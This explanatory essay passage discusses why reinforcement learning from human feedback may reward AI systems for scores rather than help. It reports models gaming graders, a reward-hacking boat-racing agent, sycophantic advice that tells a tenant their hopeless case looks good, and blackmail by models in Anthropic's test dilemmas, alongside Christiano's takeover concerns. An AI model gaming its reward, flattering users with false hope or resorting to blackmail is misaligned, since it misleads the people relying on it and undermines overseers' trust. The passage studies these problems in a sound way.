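Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, but Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he and Hinton called it a temporary fix at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. Their reason was that it rewards an AI system for getting a high score, not for helping people. As systems become more complex, they learn to game the grading. Christiano said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

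If the people rating a model's replies prefer hopeful ones, the model may learn to tell a tenant with a hopeless case that they have a good chance, even if it could infer that the tenant needs to start looking for another flat. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. That program had no information about what a race is for. Current language models can often infer what people want, so teaching them more about human wishes won't necessarily solve the problem.

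A system doesn't have to end up wanting its training reward, though. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but people also love adopted children. Training for high scores could likewise produce a model with some real concern for users, if concern was a good way to get those scores. Christiano's argument shows that we can't assume this from high scores alone.

The Anthropic experiments only partly support his worry. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning hadn't caused the blackmail, since conduct kept improving during it. But they don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if the training tasks rewarded cheating. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for such cheating to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano doesn't think any single current approach is more likely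 than not to let people control superintelligence.

### Compute, data or training targets?

Compute poorly explains the concern that models show. Three million tokens of advice, a tiny addition to the training of a model like Sonnet 4, almost eliminated misconduct in the three dilemmas. Greater capability doesn't reliably improve conduct either. In AISI's simulations, attacks became rarer in newer Claude models and more common in newer OpenAI models, although suspicion of being tested may account for some of the difference.

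Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest that compute may help make models' preferences coherent. But the researchers mostly compared models by their scores on a broad knowledge exam, and higher-scoring models may differ in data and post-training as well as compute. They also found that more capable models had more similar preferences, and suspected this was because the models had learned from much of the same text.

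Models can probably express concern so well because they learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people comforting one another and explanations of what losing a home does to a family. Anthropic has proposed the persona selection model to explain why modern training tends to produce AI systems that behave like people. But human writing also contains blackmailers, cruel landlords and murderous computers, so learning from it doesn't determine whether a model will resemble them or the people offering comfort when it has a choice.

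Whether a model shows concern for people seems to depend most on its training targets. After the same pretraining, Sonnet 4 could become a model that took the unethical option in more than a fifth of runs or one that hardly ever did, depending on which examples it was trained on next. Targets and data aren't fully separate, since developers teach a target partly through new text, and the method works only because the model already knows so much about people.

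If a company trained a model with ten times as much compute but the same data and targets, the model would probably be better at whatever those targets rewarded. That would help the tenant if the targets rewarded advice that keeps people housed, but if they rewarded replies people like to read, the tenant might just get a more convincing version of the wrong advice.
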